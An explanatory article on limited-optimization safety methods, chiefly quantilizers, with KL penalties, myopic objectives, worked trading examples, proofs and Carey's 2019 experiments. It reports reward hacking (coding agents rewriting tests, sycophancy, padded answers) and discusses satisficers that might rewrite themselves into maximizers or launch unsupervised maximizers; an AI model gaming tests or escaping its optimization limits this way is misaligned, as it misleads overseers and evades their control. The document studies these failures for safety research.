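# Safety by limiting optimization: quantilizers, KL penalties, myopic objectives and conservative agents

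## Background: imperfect objectives and the idea of optimizing less

Limited optimization is a family of AI safety methods that keep a system from pursuing its objective as hard as it could. The motivation is that designers seldom manage to write down everything they care about. Pushing very hard on an incomplete objective can lead to outcomes nobody wanted. A system that pushes less hard may stay close enough to familiar behaviour that the omissions do little damage, but it also does its job less well, at least by the score its designers gave it. Each method has a setting that trades protection against performance, and most of the research concerns what that setting actually achieves.

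### An agent told to make money

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI quotes this example in *New paper*, its announcement of her work.

A *policy* is a rule, usually probabilistic, that says what an agent does in each situation. In the trading example, it determines which trades to place given the state of the market. The *proxy reward* is the score the agent optimizes, in this case profit. The *true reward*, also called gold reward, utility or performance, is what the designers want, presumably profit from a market that still works afterwards.

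Suppose the agent could follow one of four plans, with these invented payoffs in millions:

| Plan | Proxy reward (profit) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 5 | 5 |
| Trade on better forecasts | 12 | 11 |
| Trade with heavy borrowing | 15 | 6 |
| Manipulate prices until the market breaks | 40 | −900 |

A weak search might find only the first plan. A better search finds the second, and both rewards go up. A search good enough to find the third raises profit again, but the true reward drops from 11 to 6 because borrowing brings a risk of ruin that profit doesn't measure. Pushing the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall is called *overoptimization*. The fourth plan is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring high on the proxy reward through behaviour that is poor by the true reward. An agent need not be malicious or broken to choose this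 plan, since it has the highest score on the reward the agent was given.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys many real cases of reward hacking in language models. Some models pad their answers because graders like long ones, some agree with whatever the user believes, and some coding agents rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

### Why stronger search makes a small error matter more

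A proxy that is right on average, with modest errors, would be good enough if the agent picked its plans at random. But an optimizer picks the plan with the highest score, which favors plans whose value the proxy overstates as well as plans that are good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest version. Let the true reward of a plan be $X$ and let the proxy reward be $X + Z$, where $Z$ is an independent error. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, then the expected true reward of a plan with proxy score $s$ is

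$$E[X \mid X+Z=s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the two variances are equal, half of any score is error on average. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the average error is zero for a random plan, about 1.1 for the best-scoring plan out of ten, and about 2.3 for the best-scoring plan out of a thousand. The proxy is equally accurate in all three cases, and only the amount of searching differs.

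The errors in the stock-market example are worse than this because they are biased in one direction. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that searches for the strategy with the highest apparent return, where a small share of the strategies carry a hidden cost such as a later fine or boycott. The agent's estimate leaves out that cost, so if the costly strategies are otherwise no worse than the rest, they look better. The paper compares the agent's odds of picking a costly strategy with the odds for a random pick. If the agent's odds are ten times as high and 5% of strategies are costly, the agent has a 35% chance of choosing one.

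How large the ratio gets depends on the distribution of returns. If returns are normally distributed, even a slight systematic advantage for the costly strategies makes the ratio grow without limit as the agent searches more strategies, until it is almost certain to choose a costly one. If returns are fat-tailed, some of the other strategies also earn very high returns and the ratio levels off, though sometimes at a high value. In one fat-tailed case, it settles at about 1.4 if the costly strategies' apparent returns are 5% more variable than the others', and at about 17 if they are 50% more variable. The basic model assumes that strategies are independent of each other, which is not true of real trading strategies, so these figures are mainly a guide to the direction of the effect.

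Economists and policy analysts know the general problem as *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, whose 1975 paper on British monetary policy observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. *Regressional* Goodhart is the noise effect above, which arises with any inexact proxy. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, profit may track good trading well enough until the agent's own orders are large enough to move prices. *Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on a measure that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In *adversarial*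 Goodhart, another agent games the measure, as in the possibly untrue story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Whether optimizing less is a good idea depends largely on whether the problem is regressional or extremal Goodhart. If random noise of the kind in the formula were the only problem, the agent should still take the highest-scoring plan, because the true reward in that model keeps rising with the score, though more slowly. A fall in the true reward needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they measured in language models mostly to extremal Goodhart.

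According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A proxy can therefore pass every test with a weak optimizer and then fail, perhaps abruptly, under a stronger one.

### Measuring distance from a base policy

Making a system optimize less requires a way to measure how much it is optimizing now. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimization in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that an outcome at least as good would have occurred without an optimizer. If p is 1/1024, the outcome represents 10 bits of optimization.

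The proposal needs a description of what would have happened anyway. Machine learning often has a natural candidate in the *base policy*, the reference behaviour that designers want the agent to stay close to, such as human demonstrations or a language model before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from a base policy $\pi_0$ is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

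$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes a behaviour $x$ than the old policy does, averaged over the behaviours the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose the base policy is a trader who makes a cautious trade 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and training produces a policy that makes each half the time. The bold trade is now 5 times as likely and the cautious trade 0.56 times as likely, and the natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.61 and −0.59. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms, weighted by how often the new policy makes each trade, which is 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.5 × (−0.59), or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always makes the bold trade has a divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. The divergence is infinite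 if a policy ever does something the base policy never does.

(Calling this a distance is slightly loose. Measured in the other direction, from the 50–50 policy to the original trader, the 0.51 becomes 0.37.)

If the bold trade is the better outcome, the base policy reaches it one time in ten, so a policy that always makes that trade exerts 3.3 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's count. This equals 2.30 nats, the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. KL divergence also grows with the amount of selection in *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ samples from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 nats for the best of ten and 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence climbs steadily during training, so it roughly measures how far optimization has gone.

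KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, not how much it has been optimized. Changes unrelated to the reward can increase KL divergence without optimizing anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and add little KL. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods, though it gives clean trends within a single method.

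A second reason to care about distance from the base policy is that a learned proxy reward is most reliable on behaviour similar to what it was trained on. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization pushes a model into outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where surface features come to dominate the score. An agent that stays near well-understood behaviour mostly stays where someone has had a chance to check the proxy. How much this helps depends on how good the base policy is.

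### Four restrictions and what they cost

Demski and Garrabrant put the aim informally as "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much". The proposals differ in what they ration:

- **How much to select.** A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction of the base policy's behaviour, ranked by proxy reward, instead of taking the single best option.
- **How far to move.** A *KL penalty* subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the proxy reward, so that each step away from the base policy has to pay for itself.
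- **How far ahead to look.** A *myopic objective* credits an action only with reward from the next step or few steps, which removes the direct payoff from schemes that take longer.
- **How much doubt to tolerate.** A *pessimistic* agent judges a plan by the worst value that any still-plausible model of the world assigns to it, so a plan that might be disastrous loses to a duller one that is fine on every model.

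None of these can raise the best attainable proxy reward, and this holds by construction. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies the agent could follow, let $C$ be any smaller set inside it, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$ over the whole task. The best policy in $C$ is also a member of $\Pi$, so

$$\max_{\pi \in C} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

The trading table illustrates the inequality. Forbidding price manipulation lowers the best available profit from 40 to 15. Forbidding heavy borrowing as well lowers it to 12, and taking away the forecasts lowers it to 5. A restriction never raises the best available profit, and it has no effect when it removes only plans the agent would not have chosen anyway.

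Most of the four methods do more than shrink the set of policies. A quantilizer randomizes, and the other three change what the agent maximizes. The bound still applies, because any policy they produce is in $\Pi$. But it does not cover differences caused by imperfect training. A real training run may miss the best policy by a wide margin, so a restricted run could find a higher-scoring policy than an unrestricted run did.

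The inequality applies only to the proxy reward and implies nothing about the true reward. In the table, forbidding manipulation raises the true reward from −900 to 6, forbidding heavy borrowing raises it again to 11, and forbidding the forecasts lowers it to 5. Profit falls at every step, whether the true reward rises or falls, so the designers, who see only the profit column, cannot tell where to stop.

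The harm from stopping too late depends on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. If very large errors are not too rare, further optimization can make things worse. This does not conflict with the result from Beale and colleagues, in which fat tails made the problem less severe, because those tails were in the returns themselves. A restriction that gives up some proxy reward is therefore most useful where the proxy can occasionally be wrong by an enormous amount, as when the profit column shows 40 and the market has just collapsed.

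## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the best of trusted behaviour

A quantilizer limits the damage from a bad proxy reward, even if its designers don't know where the proxy is bad. It picks at random among the better-scoring actions of a base policy that people have reason to trust, without making any action much more likely than it is under that policy. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a 2016 workshop paper. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates and extends her theorems and tests the method on three simulated tasks.

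### The algorithm

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that the base policy takes action $a$, and let $U(a)$ be the action's expected proxy reward. An action can be a single trade or a complete plan for the year. For a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1, a *q-quantilizer* works as follows:

1. List the actions the base policy might take, with their probabilities.
2. Rank them by $U$, best first.
3. Go down the list and keep actions until their base probabilities add up to $q$. If the last action overshoots, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
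4. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the kept probabilities.

Take the four trading plans from the previous section, and suppose that human traders hold the index fund 70% of the time, trade on forecasts 25%, borrow heavily 4.99% and manipulate prices 0.01%. The top tenth of this behaviour, ranked by profit, contains all of the manipulation, all of the borrowing and 5 of the 25 percentage points of forecast trading. Dividing by 0.1 gives the 0.1-quantilizer's probabilities: 0.1% manipulation, 49.9% borrowing and 50% forecasts. Other values of $q$ work the same way:

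| $q$ | Chance of manipulation | Expected profit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 12.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 15.3 | −3.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 40 | −900 |

At $q = 1$ the quantilizer keeps every action, so it imitates the base policy. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer, but only within the base policy's *support*, the actions with a base probability above zero. If human traders never manipulated prices, no value of $q$ would produce manipulation, and the smallest values would lead to heavy borrowing instead.

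Real tasks usually have too many actions to list, so the agent can instead draw a large batch from the base policy, score every draw, and choose at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$, a batch of 1,000 leaves ten candidates. Very small fractions need very large batches. Training a network to produce such choices directly is harder, and one of the researchers behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs called it an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

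### The bound on probability and the bound on cost

In the table, the chance of manipulation is always the base policy's 0.01% divided by $q$. No action can do worse than this. Write $Q_q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. Let $b$ be the last action on the list that it keeps, wholly or in part, and let $m$ be the total base probability of everything ranked above $b$. Each action above $b$ has probability exactly $\pi_0(a)/q$, and each action below $b$ has probability zero. Action $b$ gets whatever is left:

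$$Q_q(b) = 1 - \frac{m}{q} = \frac{q-m}{q}.$$

The quantilizer stopped at $b$ because $m + \pi_0(b)$ reached $q$, so $q - m$ is at most $\pi_0(b)$. It follows that for every action

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}.$$

MIRI illustrates the point with an AI system tasked with curing cancer. One way to lower cancer rates is to raise the rate of some other fatal illness, and a carelessly written objective might give that plan a high score. If human researchers would propose the plan once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it at most once in ten thousand, however high its score.

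The cost bound follows in one line. Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the true reward, so that the true reward is $U(a) - c(a)$. Assume that $c(a)$ is never negative, and let $k$ be its average under the base policy. Then the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{k}{q}.$$

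A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times as much harm on average as the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. The designers need an upper limit on $k$, which they might get from the record of how often the trusted behaviour has gone wrong, but they don't have to know which actions are harmful.

Subtracting this from the expected proxy reward gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward:

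$$E[\text{true reward}] \;\ge\; E_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

In the trading example, $k$ is about 0.79. At $q = 0.3$ the guarantee is 9.9, which is exactly what the quantilizer gets. At $q = 0.1$ the guarantee is 5.6, but the quantilizer gets 7.6. The guarantee is too low there because the formula counts the hidden costs of all the forecast trades, most of which the 0.1-quantilizer has dropped.

The formula relies on the assumption that costs are never negative. Suppose half of the base policy's actions carry a hidden loss of 100 and the other half a hidden gain of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, so the formula would put the quantilizer's cost at zero too. But a 0.5-quantilizer that happens to keep the harmful half loses 100 on average.

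### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Many other strategies also mix imitation with optimization, but Taylor's optimality theorem gives a reason to choose quantilizers. Suppose the designers know nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative and averages at most $k$ under the base policy. Then the strategy with the highest guaranteed true reward is a $q$-quantilizer for some $q$.

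The proof imagines an opponent who sees the agent's strategy and then places the hidden cost wherever it hurts most. Take any strategy $S$ and find the action $a^*$ whose probability it has raised by the largest factor over the base policy. Call that factor $t$. The opponent puts the entire cost on $a^*$, setting $c(a^*) = k/\pi_0(a^*)$ and making every other action free. The average under the base policy is still $k$, as the rules require, but under $S$ it is

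$$S(a^*) \cdot \frac{k}{\pi_0(a^*)} = t\,k.$$

So the worst-case cost depends on $S$ only through $t$. For a given $t$, the agent maximizes expected proxy reward by giving the top-ranked action the highest probability allowed, $t\,\pi_0(a)$, then doing the same for the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. A quantilizer with $q = 1/t$ does exactly this.

An agent that sometimes takes an action the base policy never takes has no guarantee, because that action could have any cost without changing $k$. Carey points out that this problem affects some natural-looking compromises, such as an agent that scores each action by a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations, then always takes the highest-scoring one. When there are very many actions, each has a tiny base probability, so always taking one of them makes $t$ enormous.

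Best-of-$n$ sampling does much better. It can select an action only if that action appears among the $n$ draws, which has probability at most $n\,\pi_0(a)$. Best-of-ten therefore has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, but it achieves slightly less proxy reward. If proxy reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, best-of-ten averages 0.91 and the 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95.

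Discarding the very highest-scoring actions as well works for designers who believe that disasters sit around the 99.99th percentile and that an action at the 99th is good enough, according to one reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (Altair, 2023). Without such a picture of the risk, it gains nothing. With the same uniform rewards, an agent that samples between the 90th and 99th percentiles makes those actions about 11 times as likely as before, just as a 0.09-quantilizer does with the top 9%. The opponent can therefore do equal damage to either, but the first agent averages 0.945 in proxy reward and the quantilizer averages 0.955.

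Designers who knew the full distribution of the errors could drop the randomness, calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile. Another reply to Altair, which considers heavy-tailed errors, warns that the best percentile is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defends modelling a badly written objective as an opponent who places costs to hurt the agent. It draws an analogy to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most inputs and slow on a few. Programmers who can't rely on getting ordinary inputs shuffle the list first, so that no particular input is reliably bad. The paper concedes that randomizing the agent's choice would achieve nothing if errors in the reward fell at random. But in the cases that worry people, the errors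 occur in the states the agent prefers, which would be a strange coincidence if they were random. This argument seems right for an agent that searches hard, given the selection effect described in the previous section.

It also matters whether an agent randomizes over actions or states. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with one sound state, worth slightly less than 1, and one faulty state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. One action leads to the sound state and many lead to the faulty one. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one ends up in the faulty state nearly all the time, because the best-looking action leads there and so do almost all the random ones. Their quantilizer randomizes over states instead, so it goes to each state half the time.

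### A safety-performance curve with a best setting

A *safety-performance curve* plots a method's performance against the protection it provides at each setting of its safety parameter. For a quantilizer, a simple case yields the whole curve.

Suppose again that proxy reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and let the average hidden cost be $k = 0.005$. The top fraction $q$ of the base policy's behaviour then has proxy rewards between $1-q$ and 1, with an average of $1 - q/2$. The guaranteed true reward is

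$$G(q) = 1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q}.$$

| $q$ | Expected proxy reward | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.740 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.100 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5.000 | −4.0005 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, but the guarantee rises and then falls. Going from $q = 1$ to $q = 0.1$ adds 0.45 to the proxy reward and only 0.045 to the possible hidden cost, so the guarantee rises. Cutting $q$ to 0.01 adds only 0.045 to the proxy reward and 0.45 to the possible hidden cost, which brings the guarantee back to its value at $q = 1$.

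To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$G'(q) = -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{q^2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \sqrt{2k}.$$

With $k = 0.005$, the best $q$ is 0.1. The guarantee is then $1 - \sqrt{2k}$, or 0.90, and the agent loses 0.05 to caution and 0.05 to possible hidden cost. A safer base policy justifies harder optimization, so if $k$ falls to 0.00005, the best $q$ falls to 0.01 and the guarantee rises to 0.99. If $k$ is 0.5 or more, no $q$ does better than plain imitation.

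Because the best $q$ depends on the square root of $k$, moderate errors in $k$ lower the guarantee only a little. A designer who chooses $q = 0.1$ when $k$ is really 0.02, four times the estimate, gets a guarantee of 0.75 instead of the best available 0.80. Large errors matter more, especially underestimates of $k$, which make $q$ too small. The guarantee then has no lower limit, because $k/q$ grows without bound as $q$ shrinks. Overestimating $k$ can at worst lead the designer to the most cautious setting, $q = 1$, which still guarantees 0.495 in the original example.

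These figures are guarantees, and the outcome may be better. The worst case at $q = 0.1$ is that all of the hidden cost is in the top tenth of the base policy's behaviour. If every action had the same hidden cost of 0.005, the cost would be 0.005 at every $q$, and the agent should maximize. The designers can't distinguish these cases if they know only the average cost, so they might settle for 0.90.

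Everitt and colleagues find a similar curve in a different setting. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. A fraction $f$ of all states may be *corrupt*, with an observed reward that has nothing to do with the true one. High-reward states are assumed to be plentiful: at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of states must pass the threshold. In the worst case every corrupt state passes and is worth nothing, so the expected true reward is at least

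$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{f}{1-\delta}\right).$$

Raising the threshold excludes mediocre states, but it also leaves fewer candidates, so corrupt states can make up a large share of them. The best threshold is $1 - \sqrt{f}$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt ($f = 0.001$), the agent falls short of a fully informed one by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that simply maximizes observed reward can fall short by nearly 1 under the same conditions.

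### The cap applies to good actions too

The bound of $1/q$ applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor considers an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. Its base policy is its attempt to imitate a human filling in the grid, which almost never produces a correct solution, so a quantilizer built on it will almost never solve the puzzle either. If the base policy succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds at most once in ten thousand. Reliable success would need a $q$ of about one in a million, and a disaster could then also be a million times as likely as under the base policy.

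A quantilizer is thus most useful on tasks where trusted behaviour is already quite good some of the time. Taylor hopes to recover part of the loss with what she calls targeted-impact quantilization. As MIRI describes it, the designers would require the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify.

The guarantee also does not establish that the base policy deserves trust. A uniform distribution, with every outcome equally likely, can be an unsafe base policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) includes a quantilizer of this type among the decision rules it analyses. If most possible outcomes involve the agent holding a great deal of power, a uniform draw will usually land on one of them, so a cap that keeps the quantilizer close to this base policy gives no protection. A base policy drawn from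 human behaviour makes these outcomes rare, provided that the humans seldom seize power.

### Satisficers and the temptation to delegate

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set target. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that such an agent may be about as dangerous as a maximizer, even though it seems a simpler way to avoid excessive optimization.

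His example is an agent with a target of nine expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. The agent could work out a suitable plan itself or, if it can rewrite its own code, turn itself into a maximizer and do the planning afterwards. The rewrite may be much simpler than the plan, and it doesn't put the target out of reach, because a maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's.

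Several readers objected that a satisficer already on course to meet its target has no reason to change. That is true, but it has no reason not to change either. Both options are good enough, and the definition leaves open which good-enough option the agent takes. Another reader asked why a satisficer would need to rewrite itself at all, when it could simply act like a maximizer. In reply, a commenter gave a contrived case in which only the rewrite will do. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns that down she gets ten. She knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected winnings are 8.5, below the target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which brings the expected winnings up to exactly nine. (An agent able to commit to a whole strategy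 in advance could simply plan to refuse the nine, but then it already behaves like a maximizer here.)

A satisficer could also build a separate maximizer to do the work. One reader worried that the maximizer would keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had met its goal.

Taylor thinks a quantilizer is less prone than a satisficer to hand its task to a maximizer, because a high score is not enough to make an action likely. A satisficer can meet its target by delegating, since the target concerns only the expected score. A quantilizer has to choose in proportion to the base policy's probabilities, and delegating to a maximizer has a base probability like any other action. If the humans behind the base policy would build and launch a powerful maximizer once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand, even if the maximizer's results put that action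 at the top of the ranking.

The argument holds only if delegation is rare in the base policy. That is plausible if the base policy consists of people answering letters or trading shares by hand, but less so if it consists of programmers, who hand problems to optimization software every day. Writing and running an optimizer would be ordinary behaviour for a quantilizer that imitates programmers, so the cap would do little to stop it from running one that was too powerful.

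## Where the quantilizer guarantee holds and where it fails

The cost bound of $k/q$ relies on the proxy reward never understating the true reward. Carey analyzes the case where it can, using the hidden part of the reward, which is the true reward minus the proxy reward. A negative value is a hidden cost, as in the previous section, and a positive value is a hidden benefit. The designers know only that hidden costs minus hidden benefits average at most $k$ under the base policy. The best strategy then depends on how large the hidden cost or benefit of a single action can be.

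### Limits on hidden benefits and hidden costs

Suppose that no action has a hidden benefit above some amount $B$, while hidden costs can be any size. Quantilizing then gives the best guarantee. The proof reuses the earlier bound. $B$ minus the hidden part is never negative, and it averages at most $k + B$ under the base policy, so it averages at most $(k+B)/q$ under the quantilizer. Rearranging gives

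$$E[\text{true reward}] \;\ge\; E_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,B.$$

With $B = 0$ this is the guarantee from the previous section. Even a small $B$ weakens the guarantee considerably, because small benefits on many ordinary actions can mask a large harm elsewhere. In the earlier example with uniform proxy rewards and $k = 0.005$, a $B$ of 0.01 lowers the guarantee at $q = 0.1$ from 0.90 to 0.81. The best setting is now a more cautious $q$ of about 0.17, which guarantees 0.84.

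If hidden costs have a limit $L$ and hidden benefits have none, quantilizing is never the best choice. A maximizer loses at most $L$, and an imitator loses at most $k$ on average. No strategy has a better guarantee than the higher of these two. A quantilizer does worse because it discards low-scoring actions entirely. An opponent can give those actions an enormous hidden benefit, which keeps the average under the base policy acceptable, and then charge the full cost $L$ on everything the quantilizer keeps. In the uniform example, the guarantees are:

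| Largest possible hidden cost | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.495 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.495 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If costs and benefits are both unbounded, only imitating the base policy guarantees a limit on expected loss. Any other strategy makes some action more likely than it is under the base policy and another less likely. The opponent can assign a huge cost to the first action and a huge benefit to the second, sized to cancel out under the base policy. Under the new strategy, the cost outweighs the benefit, so the opponent can make the expected loss arbitrarily large.

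Few real tasks have a firm limit on hidden costs. A purchasing agent with a prepaid card might have one, if overspending is the only thing that can go wrong. *When to use quantilization* considers such limits unrealistic for AI in general, because an AI's actions could do astronomical good or harm. For a fully general autonomous task, it recommends assuming no limit on either, since even an ordinary action can have complicated effects far into the future. The remaining option is imitation, for example through brain emulation or factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small pieces that a person could answer. The drawback is that such a system may think faster than people but no better.

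Quantilizing is for narrower tasks, and the post lists four conditions they would need to meet. A modest improvement on human performance must be enough. The humans must convey everything important through either the stated objective or their own behaviour. The proxy reward must rise steeply enough to make departing from human behaviour worthwhile. Finally, the AI must not make large, unnoticed benefits rarer. This last condition is easy to overlook. For example, an AI system that learns from doctors' consultations and ranks them by how quickly they resolve the patient's complaint would choose long, rambling consultations less often, although doctors occasionally discover an unrelated cancer in them.

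A discussion under the post applies the idea to hiring a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. This works if the candidates' results contain a fixed, finite amount of what one participant calls "counterfeit performance". But teachers who know about the threshold can teach to the test, and then nothing limits how much of the measured performance is counterfeit.

### The 2019 experiments

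Carey tested quantilizers on three standard simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy reward:

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | −1 for each time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time survived plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
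| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for a bumper trick | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The maximizers were ordinary reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy reward. For the quantilizers, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction $q$. An imitator was trained to copy all the demonstrations. The methods description gives values of $q$ from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

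The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. They did not consistently beat imitation, although the paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than imitation, while larger values of $q$ made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

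This is nearly the opposite of what the theory would predict. Quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three where the hidden part of the reward has an upper limit (the bumper trick can only lose points). Hopper has no guarantee, but people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so the top-ranked demonstrations were also better by the true reward.

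The guarantee also assumes an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximate one. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. In Hopper, the network predicted a distribution over movements for each joint, and the agent used the average. The theorem requires drawing at random from demonstrated behaviour, but the average of two demonstrated movements may be one that no demonstrator made. The experiments are better evidence that copying good demonstrations avoids some reward hacking than that the $k/q$ bound holds in practice.

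### Many small steps can remove the bound

The theory treats the agent's choice as a single action. Most agents make many choices, and the cap on each one multiplies.

Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, and the base policy takes each step with probability 1% once the earlier ones are done. The base probability of the whole plan is then $0.01^5$, or 1 in 10 billion. An agent that quantilizes each step separately at $q = 0.01$ can multiply each step's probability by up to 100, from 1% to 100%. If the harmful step ranks highest every time, the agent carries out the plan with certainty. Quantilizing over complete five-step plans at the same $q$ multiplies the plan's probability by at most 100, so the agent carries it out with probability at most 1 in 100 million.

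To keep the total factor at 100 while choosing one step at a time, the agent would need a $q$ of $0.01^{1/5}$, or about 0.4, at each of five steps. Over a thousand steps, $q$ would have to be about 0.995, so the agent could discard only the worst half percent of its options each time, which is hardly different from imitation.

The guarantee holds when an agent quantilizes each decision separately, provided the decisions are independent. Taylor analyzed a sequence of independent games in which both rewards and hidden costs add up. If an agent answers a thousand unrelated letters and each has an average hidden cost of $k$ under the base policy, quantilizing each answer keeps the total expected cost to at most $1000k/q$, which is $1/q$ times the base policy's cost. Quantilizing over the whole batch would be needlessly strict. However, it is hard to know that no harmful plan spans several of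 the letters.

Vanessa Kosoy's version avoids having to choose between single steps and whole plans. It applies to a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning: an agent moves between states, and the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The hidden cost takes the form of an unknown, non-negative penalty attached to each state. A policy's *occupancy measure* records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and only the visits matter here. Write $Z_\pi(s)$ for the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later time counting for less, and $Z_0(s)$ for the base policy's share. If the penalties average at most $k$ under the base policy, the best guarantee comes from maximizing

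$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; k \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_0(s)},$$

where $R(s)$ is the proxy reward in state $s$. The second term appears because an opponent would put the entire penalty on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor.

If a delivery robot's base policy spends 1% of its time on a railway line, a new policy that spends 20% there multiplies that state's share by 20. With $k = 0.005$, the new policy must get at least 0.1 more proxy reward to compensate. A policy that always completes the five-step plan makes the final state about 10 billion times as common. The formula bases the required extra reward on that factor, even though no single step became more than 100 times as likely.

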